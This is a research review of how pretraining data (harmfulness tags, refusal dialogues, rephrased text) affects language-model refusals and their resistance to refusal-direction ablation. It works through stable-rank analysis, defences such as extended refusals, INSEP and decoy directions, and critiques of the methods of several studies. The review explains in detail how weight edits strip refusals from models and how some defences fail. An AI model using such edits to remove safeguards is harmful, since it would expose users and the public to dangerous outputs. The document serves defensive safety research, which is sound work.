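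The training method nearly guarantees the last-layer result. The tag's own weights already separate harmful from harmless text in that layer, and they are trained on nearly the same labels as the probes. GPT-4o-mini's scores define "unsafe" for the probes, and the classifiers that decided where to put the tags were trained to reproduce those scores. The earlier layers are more informative because the tag's weights are not applied to them directly. A better harm signal there suggests that the model builds its estimate of harm over many layers.

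Models trained with tags from the start of pretraining had the cleanest separation, but under ordinary decoding they usually complied with more harmful requests than models whose tags began at 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. This fits the distinction between recognising harm and declining. SafeBeam uses the tag's probability directly, so a more accurate estimate should help it. Ordinary decoding does not use that probability, so a better estimate helps only if other parts of the model use it.

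Sam and colleagues offer two hypotheses. For ordinary decoding, a model may benefit from learning general language and knowledge first. Safety data that arrives too early might compete with that learning and produce shallow rules, while later data can build on stable representations. For SafeBeam, the model needs to associate the tag accurately with harmful text, and an early start gives it longer to learn this. The first hypothesis has not been tested directly. The probe results support the second, but the GCG result fits poorly with it, because a later start gave better protection there even with SafeBeam.

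A more basic problem is that an earlier start also means more intervention data. The schedules applied the interventions for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, so timing must matter too. But safety could still peak at some middle amount, since too much synthetic text might make a model worse. Each schedule also seems to have had only one pretraining run, so some of the differences could be chance.

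### Timing with matched data

Minder and colleagues avoided the problem of quantity by using the same material for early and late training. They had a language model write short comments on about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, covering all the harmful ones and a similar amount of harmless text. Each comment is written in the first person as the intended assistant and judges the document against a written set of principles. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the final stage, called midtraining. Both trained on exactly the same tokens in total and then had identical post-training. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

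Adding the comments only in midtraining was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks, and it did so as well as the model trained on them early, or slightly better. Early comments improved choices in moral dilemmas more, such as whether to report faked results in a drug trial. The early model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late one. The gap was about 4 points in smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers scored these choices by the probability the model gave each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

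*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which added synthetic text about AI systems behaving well or badly, also supports late intervention. Inserting the text in the last 9 per cent or the last 1 per cent of training changed the base models' behaviour more than spreading it throughout. Together with the results of Sam and colleagues under ordinary decoding, this suggests that a model can learn to resist harmful requests without safety data from the start. None of these studies compares early and late tags with the amount of tagging held constant.

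Starting early also gave no clear advantage in keeping refusals intact during later training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from post-training brought the rate back to about 2 per cent for every model. The chemistry results are less encouraging than those of Maini and colleagues' mathematics test, although the two studies used different interventions and fine-tuning data.

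Minder and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from their models. Refusals broke down in all of them, and fell most in the models trained with comments. They suggest that better training may give a model a sharper representation of harm, which an edit can find and cancel more easily. If so, the cleaner separation that tags produce would help both SafeBeam and an attacker. But they did not measure how sharp the representations were, and a model that refuses more to begin with has room for a larger drop. Agnihotri and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to tagged models.

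Removing the refusal direction made the models trained with comments from the start do worse on the moral dilemmas, but they still chose the risky option less often than the other models. So at least some of what they had learned in pretraining did not depend on that direction, even though their refusals did.

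## Refusal dialogues: why repeated openings concentrate refusal

Harmfulness tags train a model to recognise harm but not to respond to it. Refusal dialogues supply a response, and in the Safety Pretraining models they lowered the attack success rate by 8.5 points, measured after fine-tuning on mathematics. Recent research on post-training suggests that the wording of refusals also affects how easily someone can remove the model's refusal behaviour. If most refusals open with the same word, training pushes the model's activations the same way for every harmful request, and refusal may end up concentrated in one direction.

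### How RefuseWeb turns harmful pages into refusals

Maini and colleagues built RefuseWeb, a collection of dialogues, by having a language model turn each web page with a harm score of 4 or 5 into a conversation between a user and an assistant. The user asks for something based on the harmful part of the page, such as help with fraud, hacking, harassment or disinformation. The assistant's reply has to acknowledge the request without judging the user, decline clearly, explain briefly what is wrong with the request and, where appropriate, suggest an alternative.

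The researchers then replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. In post-training, by contrast, every refusal comes from the same assistant and follows the same template.

Refusals learned in post-training also tend to be short and uniform. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Llama 2 7B. The model began all three answers with "I cannot provide" when asked about intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, organised shoplifting and breaking into cryptocurrency wallets.

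RefuseWeb's replies should vary more in content because each has to explain what is wrong with a particular request, but their openings may still be repetitive. The instructions give every reply the same order and do not ask for varied wording, so the model writing them could easily have reused a few stock phrases to acknowledge requests. Changing the speakers' names does not vary the refusal's first word, because the names come before it.

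### Why a shared first word gives a shared direction

In a case study of OLMo 2 1B, Labunets traced the refusal direction to the first word of the refusals used in training. The argument starts with *h*, the last-layer activation just before the model begins its answer. Each token in the model's vocabulary has a vector *w*, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix *W*. The dot product of *h* and *w* gives each token's score, and the softmax function turns these scores into a list of probabilities, *p*.

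Suppose the training example is a refusal whose first token is *r*. The loss on that token is −log p(r), which is small when the model expects *r*. Differentiating the loss with respect to *h* gives

gradient = W(p − eᵣ) = Wp − wᵣ,

where eᵣ is a list with 1 in the position for token *r* and 0 everywhere else. Wp is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training reduces the loss by moving against the gradient, so it pushes *h* towards wᵣ and away from the tokens the model currently expects.

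Suppose a model gives probability to only three opening words. For one harmful request, the probabilities are 0.1 for "I", 0.6 for "Sure" and 0.3 for "Here". If the training refusal begins with "I", the push adds 0.9 times the vector for "I" and subtracts 0.6 times the vector for "Sure" and 0.3 times the vector for "Here". For a second request, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the push from a refusal beginning with "I" adds 0.8 times the vector for "I" and subtracts 0.2 and 0.6 times the other two. Both pushes are mainly towards the vector for "I", even if the requests have nothing in common. If the second refusal had begun with "That", its push would have been mainly towards the vector for "That".

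Labunets measures the variety of openings with a matrix that has one row per refusal. Each row has a 1 in the column for the refusal's first token and 0 elsewhere. The sum of the squared entries is the number of refusals, *N*. No refusal has two first tokens, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are simply the number of times each opening occurs. The stable rank is therefore

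stable rank = N / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (frequency of the commonest opening).

| First tokens of 100 refusals | Distinct openings | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All "I" | 1 | 1 |
| 80 "I", the other 20 all different | 21 | 1.25 |
| 50 "I", the other 50 all different | 51 | 2 |
| Ten openings, 10 refusals each | 10 | 10 |

Stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening. If half the refusals in a dataset with 51 openings begin the same way, its stable rank can be much lower than that of a dataset with ten openings. Adding a few unusual refusals to a large uniform set has almost no effect. Changing "I cannot help" to "I'm sorry" also has almost no effect if the tokeniser starts both with "I".

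Varied openings can help much less if the model already strongly favours one opening. Suppose a model is certain to begin with "I", and the new refusals are divided equally among *m* other openings. Every push then subtracts the vector for "I", and this shared part limits the stable rank of the p − eᵣ rows to 2m/(m + 1). That is about 1.8 for ten openings and stays below 2 for any *m*.

### From the last layer to the middle of the model

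The formula applies to the last layer, but in OLMo 2 1B the most effective refusal directions come from the middle layers. The gradient at one layer equals the gradient at the next layer multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes how small changes pass through the layer. To relate the last layer to the middle ones, Labunets first considers an idealised case in which the Jacobian is the same for every training example and well conditioned, meaning that it stretches all directions by similar amounts. If κ is the ratio of the Jacobian's greatest stretch to its least, passing through the layer can change the stable rank by at most a factor of κ².

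Neither assumption holds exactly in a transformer. The Jacobian depends on the prompt, partly because attention does. The limits also become very loose over several layers. With κ = 2, one layer could change the stable rank by up to a factor of 4, and eight layers by up to a factor of about 65,000. Labunets therefore measured the change directly and tested how well a single linear map shared by all examples could reproduce it.

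Training changes the model's activations by changing its weights, and the activations don't always change in proportion to the gradient. The derivation also leaves out every token of the refusal after the first, and it covers only supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Labunets cites earlier work suggesting that safety fine-tuning makes its largest changes at the first few tokens of an answer, so the first token is a reasonable place to start.

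### Tests on the unchanged model

Labunets first tested whether training on refusals would move activations in the way expected from the refusal direction. For each prompt, with 60 drawn from each of seven sets, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first token of an answer, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the original weights. The answers were the model's own refusals, answers it gave after directional ablation, or random English words.

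In the model's middle layers, training steps on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps on the other two kinds of answer moved them the opposite way. These movements had a low stable rank of 1 to 3, about the same as the shifts that harmful prompts cause in the finished model.

The match was only partial, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 between the main axis of the movements and the refusal direction. With the average movement removed, the overlap between the remaining directions in the middle layer depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the answer was a refusal. The backward movement for random words is also unsurprising, because a model that is about to refuse will move away from refusal when trained to say almost anything else. The test shows that training on first tokens could produce much of the refusal direction, but not that it did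 so when OLMo was trained.

The second test varied the openings and kept the prompts fixed. Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that OLMo refused with an answer beginning "I", and paired them with refusals drawn from a set of one to 16 phrases, each with a different first token. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the variety of openings in every layer examined, but it soon levelled off in the last layer because the model's predictions stayed the same throughout. The stable rank in a middle layer was on average 2.3 times as high as in the last. The shared linear map reproduced the gradients fairly well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but its estimate of the change in stable rank was off by about a third, even on the examples used to fit it.

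In the third test, which connected variety to ablation, Labunets assembled nine sets of 80 prompts that OLMo refused. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, which has a reference answer for each prompt. The number of different first tokens in the reference refusals ranged from one to 16 across the sets. Sets with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank. Ablation had less effect on these sets, though the refusal gap shrank only slightly.

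This is weaker evidence about training because all nine sets were tested on the same model. Prompts whose reference refusals open in different ways may also differ more in subject, which could raise the stable rank by itself. OLMo's own refusals were much more uniform than the reference refusals, so the model mostly did not use the openings that were varied.

### Fine-tuning on one to 16 openings

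In the most direct test, Labunets trained separate copies of the OLMo assistant to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's training refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, used about equally often. Because the questions were harmless, the model had not already learned to refuse them. To make the refusal gaps comparable, the analysis matched refusal rates by using the first saved version of each copy that refused at least 60 per cent of the questions.

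As the number of openings increased, the stable rank of the activations rose, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and the refusal gap shrank. Labunets followed two of the models through training. The gap peaked at 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with 16, which on 40 questions is a loss of 22 and 15 refusals respectively.

Seven questions are too few to estimate the effect precisely. In both models the gap was large for only a short part of training and then shrank, so its size depends on when it is measured. Labunets argues that choosing the first version to reach 60 per cent compares the models near their most vulnerable point. The experiment does not show what would happen after much longer training.

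Labunets removed only one direction at a time and estimated it from the same questions used to test the model. Reusing the questions makes removal more likely to work, so the refusals that remained are stronger evidence of resistance. But testing only one direction weakens that evidence, because refusals that survive removing one direction may not survive removing several, as Winninger found in Qwen2.5 7B.

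### Refusals that begin with an explanation

Abu Shairah and colleagues changed the form of refusals more drastically. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a compact pattern in the activations that is easy to find and remove. Their extended refusals begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly refuse and give a short ethical rationale. For example, a reply to a question about faking email addresses for phishing first explains what email spoofing is, then declines, then describes the harm phishing does.

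The researchers had GPT-4o write extended refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture. They tested the original and fine-tuned models on 550 other harmful questions, before and after directional ablation. For each model, they tried ablating many candidate directions and chose the one that reduced refusals furthest while leaving most answers coherent.

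| Model | Original model: refusals before / after | Extended refusals: refusals before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 / 20.7 per cent | 100 / 92.7 per cent |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 / 15.1 per cent | 100 / 90.9 per cent |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 / 13.6 per cent | 100 / 96.7 per cent |

The difference is far larger than in Labunets's experiments, and it appears in all three models. It also fits Labunets's account, because an extended refusal tends to begin with the name of its topic, so the first token varies from prompt to prompt.

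However, the experiment cannot show that the openings were responsible. Extended refusals are also longer, give reasons, and put the refusal itself later in the answer. The original models had no extra training, so some of the benefit might come from training on 4,289 more safety examples of any kind. Fine-tuning the same models on short refusals to the same prompts would have tested this. Short refusals with varied openings would also be a useful comparison.

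The scoring is a separate problem because a judge model classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and the researchers counted the safe ones as refusals. A model trained on extended refusals might lose the refusal but still produce the neutral overview, which a judge could reasonably call safe. Some of the surviving "refusals" might therefore be harmless explanations.

Some of the answers counted as refusals after ablation might be damaged text. After ablation, 11 per cent of the answers from the extended-refusal version of Llama were incoherent, and its MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8. In the smaller Qwen model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 26.7 to 49.5. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is the best evidence for the method, since it kept 90.9 per cent of its refusals while 98.7 per cent of its answers stayed coherent and its MMLU score fell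 by only half a point. Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret the damage in the other models as a sign that refusal has become tied to general abilities. If so, removing refusal would also make the model less useful to an attacker.

To explain the result, the researchers measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation reduced this distance by 34 per cent in the original Qwen 3B and by 10 per cent in the extended-refusal version. In Llama the reductions were closer, at 26 and 18 per cent respectively. But the distances do not explain the refusal rates very well. After ablation, harmful and harmless prompts were still further apart in the original Llama (83) than in the extended-refusal version (61), yet the original refused only 20.7 per cent of harmful questions and the extended-refusal version refused 92.7 per cent. This is further evidence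 that recognising harm is separate from refusing the request.

Extended refusals may also make the refusal direction harder to estimate, even if refusal still depends on a single direction. Researchers usually estimate the direction from activations just before the answer begins. At that point, a model trained on short refusals must either refuse or answer. A model trained on extended refusals first gives an overview of the topic, much as it might in a helpful answer, and refuses only afterwards. The usual estimate might therefore miss a single direction that controls refusal later in the answer. Measuring activations just before the explicit refusal would help to distinguish this case from one where refusal is spread across several directions.

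### How related defences did in wider tests

Later studies have compared several defences against ablation but left out extended refusals. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *INSEP*, including extended refusals, and note that the original study used one kind of attack, compared the method with no other defence, and did not repeat the training with different random seeds. The figures of 90 per cent and above therefore still come only from the original experiment.

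Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training each defence three times per model. They used five attacks, four of them based on removing refusal from the weights. Their main score falls if a model gives harmful answers, becomes incoherent, avoids questions, refuses harmless requests or loses knowledge. Every defence except their own, INSEP, scored worse than no defence on at least one model.

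Some defences looked safe only because they had damaged the model. One version of Llama 3.2 1B gave almost no harmful answers but also refused 86 per cent of harmless requests. The same problem could affect any study that reports only refusals after ablation, though Abu Shairah and colleagues at least measured coherence and general knowledge.

Unlike varied refusals, INSEP trains the model to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the estimated refusal direction while keeping its usual answers to both. It had the highest average score, 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. INSEP's designers ran the comparison themselves, using the other methods' published settings. INSEP stayed ahead on Qwen2.5 7B, where they also tuned several of the other methods. But after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defended version of the Llama model,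 including the one trained with INSEP, gave about as many harmful answers as the undefended one.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tried to hide the refusal signal by editing a finished model's weights. The edit replaces activations that trigger refusal with random stand-ins, or aliases, and adjusts later computations to respond to them. It improved refusal after ablation modestly on Llama 3 8B and more on Gemma 2 9B. However, the attack on Gemma still partly succeeded, and the edited model's score on school mathematics fell from 56 to 34 per cent. Truong tested one attack. In Brugere and colleagues' wider comparison of seven defences, refusal aliases had the lowest average score, below that of the undefended models, partly because the answers were often incoherent or evasive.

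Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a strong false signal to a model so that the usual estimate of the refusal direction picks out a harmless direction instead. On Llama 3 8B, ablation succeeded on only 1.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 85 per cent without the defence. The method does not change the real refusal mechanism, so this small refusal gap is not evidence that refusal is spread out. Repeatedly re-estimating and removing directions raised the worst-case success rate to 65 per cent, and the rate reached 58 per cent against even the best of the defences that rely on further training. Neither Labunets's experiments nor those on extended refusals include a test of this kind.

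### What this means for pretraining text

Two pretraining corpora with the same number of refusals could still produce different geometry. If four-fifths of the refusals in one corpus open with "I" and those in the other are split evenly among ten openings, Labunets's account predicts that the first corpus will produce more concentrated refusal. How refusals are written may therefore matter more for concentration than whether the corpus contains them.

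RefuseWeb's refusals might open in varied ways or mostly repeat one opening. The dataset is public, so anyone could count the first tokens of its refusals and calculate their stable rank. If one opening dominates, adding RefuseWeb to a model's training data might strengthen a single refusal direction even as it lowers the attack success rate. The moral education texts avoid this particular problem because they are articles, not replies.

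Varied openings might help more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. A finished assistant usually has a habitual way of opening refusals, which limits how much new openings can raise the stable rank in the last layer. A model early in pretraining has no such habit. This also suggests that varied refusals would work best if they came before many uniform ones in training.

The effect might be weaker in pretraining. The model learns to predict every token of a dialogue, including the request, the explanation and the suggested alternative, so the first token of the refusal is a small part of what it learns. Refusal dialogues are also mixed with much unrelated text. Finally, post-training may teach the model a standard opening regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

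Varying the wording of refusals may also fail to create independent mechanisms. Joad and colleagues found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but a direction estimated from all 11 together still suppressed refusals broadly. Ten ways of opening a refusal could all depend on one earlier decision to refuse. Changing the first word would then spread out the activations that control wording but leave that decision as concentrated as before.

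No one has yet tested the idea by pretraining models from scratch. A direct test would pretrain two models on data with the same requests, number of refusals and reasons for refusing, changing only how the refusals begin. After identical post-training, researchers would remove one direction from each model, then several, and check that any remaining refusals were coherent and genuine. Pretraining each version more than once would show whether any difference exceeded the variation between runs.

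## Removing one direction from each model: the direct test

The most direct test of whether pretraining text concentrates or spreads safety is an October 2025 experiment by Agnihotri and colleagues. They removed one direction from each of six finished Safety Pretraining models and counted refusals before and after. Models whose pretraining data combined rephrased text with harmfulness tags or refusal dialogues kept more of their refusals than the others. The researchers concluded that combining these signals spreads safety across the model's representations, but they did not measure the representations, and the results have other possible explanations.

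### Twenty systems, 2,000 answers

Of the six models, one was pretrained on raw text, one on safe text only (documents with a safety score of 0), and one on safe and rephrased text. The other three were pretrained on safe and rephrased text plus tags, refusal dialogues or both. The paper does not list moral education texts for any of the six. For comparison, the study included four widely used open models: SmolLM2 1.7B, GLM-4 9B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. It used an original and an edited version of each of the ten models, for a total of 20 systems.

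Every system answered the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. Under its instructions, any attempt to fulfil the request, even a partial one, was a non-refusal, while steering the user towards general safety advice was a refusal.

To check the judge, two people labelled all 20 systems' answers to ten of the prompts, only five of which were harmful. They didn't see which model had written each answer, and they agreed on 195 of the 200. GPT-5 correlated with the human labels at about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for a keyword rule, while one of the smaller judges had a negative correlation. These correlations compare the number of refusals per system, so a judge could mislabel individual answers and still score well if its errors cancelled out.

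A poor judge could have changed the result. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that GPT-5 marked as compliance, so using either as the judge might have made the edit seem to have little effect. Several other judges missed refusals by edited models, which would have made the edit look more effective than it was.

### Which models kept refusing

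The paper gives the counts for each model in charts and describes the pattern in words, which the table follows.

| Model | Refusals of harmful prompts after the edit |
|---|---|
| Raw text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe and rephrased text | Fell a lot, from a high starting point |
| The same, plus tags | Fell slightly, from a high starting point |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | Fell less than without the dialogues |
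| The same, plus both | Barely changed, the smallest fall of the six |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Fell sharply |
| GLM-4 9B | Fell |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fell further than GLM-4 |
| Qwen3 14B | Did not fall |

Rephrased text evidently did not give the model a second basis for refusal that still worked after this edit. The model refused most of the harmful prompts before the edit, so an ordinary safety test would not have shown how much of that refusal the edit would remove.

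The result for tags is more surprising, because tags teach a model to recognise harm rather than to decline requests, and the paper mentions no tag-aware decoding. Perhaps instruction tuning linked refusal to the harm signal that the tags had already built, so that refusal depended on more than a single direction. Nobody has tested this. The result also contrasts with that of Minder and colleagues, whose models pretrained with comments lost the most refusals after ablation.

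Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout, so the resistant models were not refusing everything. But the study did not check whether the edited models still wrote coherent, useful answers. It also did not remove random directions for comparison. Winninger's test of Qwen3 1.7B showed that this control matters in models this small. Some of the lost refusals may therefore reflect general damage to the models.

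### Is "spread" the right explanation?

Removing one direction had little effect, and from this Agnihotri and colleagues inferred that safety was spread out. They did not train probes on the models' activations, calculate ranks or remove a second direction.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which compares older and newer open models, lists three other possible explanations for the same behaviour, none of which involves a change in how a model represents refusal. Later layers may partly compensate for the edit, some architectures let part of the removed direction back in, and the prompts used to estimate the direction may contaminate it. The six Safety Pretraining models share an architecture, so the second explanation can't account for the differences between them, but the other two could.

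The paper also calls "refusal-only" interventions the most fragile, but its results can't support this, because none of the six models was pretrained on refusal dialogues without rephrased text. The closest model, which had rephrased text and refusal dialogues but no tags, was one of the three that held up better. "Refusal-only" may instead mean models that learned to refuse only in instruction tuning, such as the one pretrained on raw text. The claim would then fit the results, but it would not be evidence against putting refusal dialogues in the pretraining text.

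Post-training may not have been the same for all six models either. Five of the published model names contain "mix_ift_v4", where "ift" probably stands for instruction fine-tuning, but the name of the full combination, the most resistant model, contains "mix_ift_v9". A newer instruction-tuning mix could account for some or all of its extra resistance. A fairer comparison looks possible because the developers' public list of models, locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, includes a v9 version of the model with rephrased text and tags.

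### What 50 prompts can establish

If a model refuses 40 of 50 harmful prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. Comparing the original and edited models on the same prompts is somewhat more sensitive, but even if every change is from refusal to compliance, at least six answers must change, a drop of 12 percentage points, for a standard paired test to reach significance at the 5 per cent level.

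Comparing the drop in refusals between two models is harder still. Suppose that, on 50 prompts, the edit turns 5 refusals into answers in one model and 12 in another. If the answers are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the 14-point difference runs from about zero to 28 points. A large loss in one model and almost none in another is unlikely to be due to chance, but 50 prompts are too few to reliably rank three models that all lost little.

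The paper has no error bars, and its checklist gives the reason as "Too expensive." Repeating the pretraining would have been expensive, but calculating a confidence interval for a proportion costs nothing. More prompts were probably affordable too, since GPT-5 judged all 2,000 answers for $5.07.

The choice of prompts can affect the result, as can their number. Young tested models on 972 harmful prompts and found that a newer Gemma model kept more refusals than an older one after direction-based edits. The whole difference came from one collection of requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the older model kept more refusals.

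### A direction that may miss refusal

The most serious doubt is about the direction being removed. The edit is ordinary directional ablation, but the paper describes an unusual way of finding the direction. The researchers recorded activations for small sets of harmful and harmless prompts. They subtracted each set's mean from its activations ("mean-center them within each class"), combined the two sets, and took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the combined activations vary most.

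Centring within each class subtracts the harmful average *m* from every harmful activation and the harmless average *b* from every harmless one. Both sets then have an average of zero, and the difference between them, d = m − b, has gone. For two sets of equal size, the covariance matrix, which determines the principal components, is

total covariance = covariance within the classes + ¼ d dᵀ.

Centring all the activations on one shared average keeps both terms, but centring each class on its own average keeps only the first. With per-class centring, the principal component therefore captures whatever varies most among prompts of the same class, such as topic or length.

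If two harmful prompts have activations (6, 2) and (6, −2), and two harmless ones have (0, 2) and (0, −2), the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0). Centring all four activations on their shared average, (3, 0), gives variances of 9 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so the first principal component is also (1, 0). Centring each class on its own average instead turns every activation into (0, 2) or (0, −2), so the first principal component is (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves the harmful prompts at (6, 0) and the harmless ones at (0, 0), so a model that refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3 would still refuse both harmful prompts. Its safety behaviour would look spread out across several directions even though it depends on only one.

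This may be a fault in the description rather than the experiment. The researchers say they followed the recipe in Labonne's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), which uses the difference in means. A similar-sounding method centres each matched pair of prompts on the pair's own average, and it preserves the difference. The study's code should show which version they ran.

The results suggest that the direction was related to refusal in at least some models. After it was removed, SmolLM2, Llama 3.3 and the rephrase-only model refused many fewer prompts, which would be unlikely if the direction were irrelevant. Class-centring could still produce a refusal-related direction if a model refused some of the harmful prompts used for the estimate and answered others, because refusal would then vary within the harmful class.

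That possibility is a problem for the study because the method would work worst on the models that refuse harmful prompts most consistently, and those models would look robust for that reason alone. But it cannot fully explain the results, because the rephrase-only model also refused most harmful prompts and was still vulnerable.

Even a sound method can estimate the direction inaccurately. If refusal depends on one direction and the estimate is off by an angle θ, removing the estimated direction leaves a fraction sin²θ of the signal along the true direction at that layer. An error of 30 degrees leaves a quarter of the signal, and one of 60 degrees leaves three-quarters.

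Differences of this size do occur between methods. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared three estimates of a direction for declining factual questions in Qwen3 1.7B, which lay 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing activations along any of the three still turned most of the model's wrong answers into responses that opened like refusals. The choice of prompts can matter as much as the method. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that, in one small Qwen model, removing directions estimated from topic-matched prompts had no effect, while removing directions estimated from unmatched prompts eliminated refusal.

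### Qwen3 and other models that resist

The missing effect on Qwen3 14B is consistent with Winninger's result, which used the difference in means and also showed almost no effect at 14 billion parameters. This suggests that the method didn't fail here, even though removing one direction works well on smaller Qwen3 models. The table gives attack success rates, and its five directions come from Winninger's own method.

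| Model | Unedited | One difference-in-means direction removed | Five directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 per cent | 51 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 per cent | 7 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 per cent | 6 per cent | 19 per cent |

The two studies therefore agree about Qwen3 14B, although Winninger counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained harmful information, a stricter test than not refusing. Their agreement makes it less likely that class-centring alone explains the missing effect.

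In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the difference-in-means direction raised the attack success rate to 7 per cent, and removing the first direction from Winninger's method raised it to 20 per cent. Removing five directions raised it to 73 per cent, so a failure with one direction does not show that removing a few more would also fail. In the 14-billion-parameter model, removing even five directions did little to raise the rate. Refusal may be spread more widely in that model, or the search may have missed the directions that matter. The model's general-knowledge score also fell after the edits, and Winninger could not explain why.

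Some small models also keep refusing most harmful requests after one direction is removed. A forum post, *Single Direction vs Low-Rank Refusal in Small LLMs*, applied the same method to seven chat models and had an AI judge score their compliance with 100 harmful prompts. Removing the best single direction left compliance at about 96 per cent in Qwen3 1.7B and 80 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 21 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B and 15 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B. Removing four directions from Llama 3.2 1B raised its compliance to 36 per cent.

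Some of these models resist removal of one direction and others of similar size don't. Nobody varied their pretraining text in a controlled way, so the difference could come from almost anything in how their developers built them. Because the cause may have nothing to do with tags or refusal dialogues, one pretraining run per mixture is weak evidence that the mixture affects this resistance.

### What the study still supports

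The strongest comparison is among three of the models that share the v4 label. The first was trained on safe and rephrased text, the second on the same text plus tags, and the third on the same text plus refusal dialogues. The second and third models both lost fewer refusals than the first under the same edit. It is reasonable to conclude that, in this series, adding either tags or refusal dialogues to rephrased text made refusal harder to remove by this method. The full combination's lead is less certain because its name has a different label.

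The rephrase-only result shows that a model can refuse most harmful requests in an ordinary test and lose many of those refusals after one small edit. Developers of open-weight models therefore need to test the edited version as well. Agnihotri and colleagues recommend this, and their study justifies it even if they are wrong about why some models kept refusing after the edit.

I put much less weight on the claim that the combined signals spread safety across the representation space. The results fit that claim, but they also fit safety being concentrated in one direction that was estimated poorly. More than a year later, Young still cited this study as the closest evidence on whether newer safety training makes refusal harder to remove.

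### An experiment that could settle it

A better test could give the same base models identical instruction tuning, repeated with several random seeds. Testing the models at similar refusal rates, as Labunets did, would keep their refusal gaps comparable. Testing the claim about refusal-only training requires at least one more model, pretrained on safe text and refusal dialogues without rephrased text. Repeating the pretraining for two or three of the mixtures would show how much models vary by chance.

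The researchers should estimate each model's refusal direction in several ways and from several sets of prompts. Using several kinds of edit is not enough, because they can all rely on the same estimate. Three of the attacks that Brugere and colleagues tested did so, and a poor estimate would have weakened all three. The best layer can also differ between models, so the researchers should choose it separately for each one, using prompts that are not in the final test.

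They would then remove one, three and five directions from each model, along with equal numbers of random directions, and check that the answers were still coherent. With 500 harmful prompts, the confidence interval around an 80 per cent refusal rate would shrink to about 3.5 percentage points either side. They would also calculate stable ranks from the same prompts for every model to see whether the models that resist removal also have more varied activations.

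| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One estimate has little effect, but another single direction removes nearly all refusals | Safety is concentrated, and the first estimate missed it |
| No single direction removes many refusals, but removing several does | Safety is spread over those directions |
| Random directions remove as many refusals as the estimated ones | The edit causes general damage |
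| The removed signal returns in later layers | Later layers compensate for the edit |
| Refusals survive every removal | Safety is spread more widely, or the search missed the relevant directions |

The second result would support the claim about pretraining only if models trained with tags or refusal dialogues needed more directions removed than the rephrase-only model before they stopped refusing. This difference would also have to hold across random seeds and repeated pretraining runs. If removing a better estimate of one direction stopped refusals in the tagged models as easily as in the others, the 2025 ranking would mostly reflect how hard each model's refusal direction was to find.

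## What post-training keeps and changes

All six models that Agnihotri and colleagues edited had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to refuse regardless of what its pretraining text contained. Much of the evidence suggests that post-training also determines where refusal sits, but pretraining text can still matter. In the model family that researchers have followed most closely, a working refusal direction appears only in post-training, and different training methods arrange refusal differently. Yet two models can refuse equally often after the same instruction tuning and later lose very different amounts of refusal because the last part of their pretraining text differed.

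### Refusal at each stage of OLMo 2

In the five versions of OLMo 2 1B that Labunets compared, the refusal direction starts to work after supervised fine-tuning. Removing the estimated direction had almost no effect on the base model, which seldom refused, but a clear effect on the fine-tuned version. The other three versions came from later stages, one after the preference-training method DPO and two after that, the last being the finished assistant.

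The geometry changed little after supervised fine-tuning. The direction at that stage was almost the same as the finished assistant's, and the stable rank was similar.

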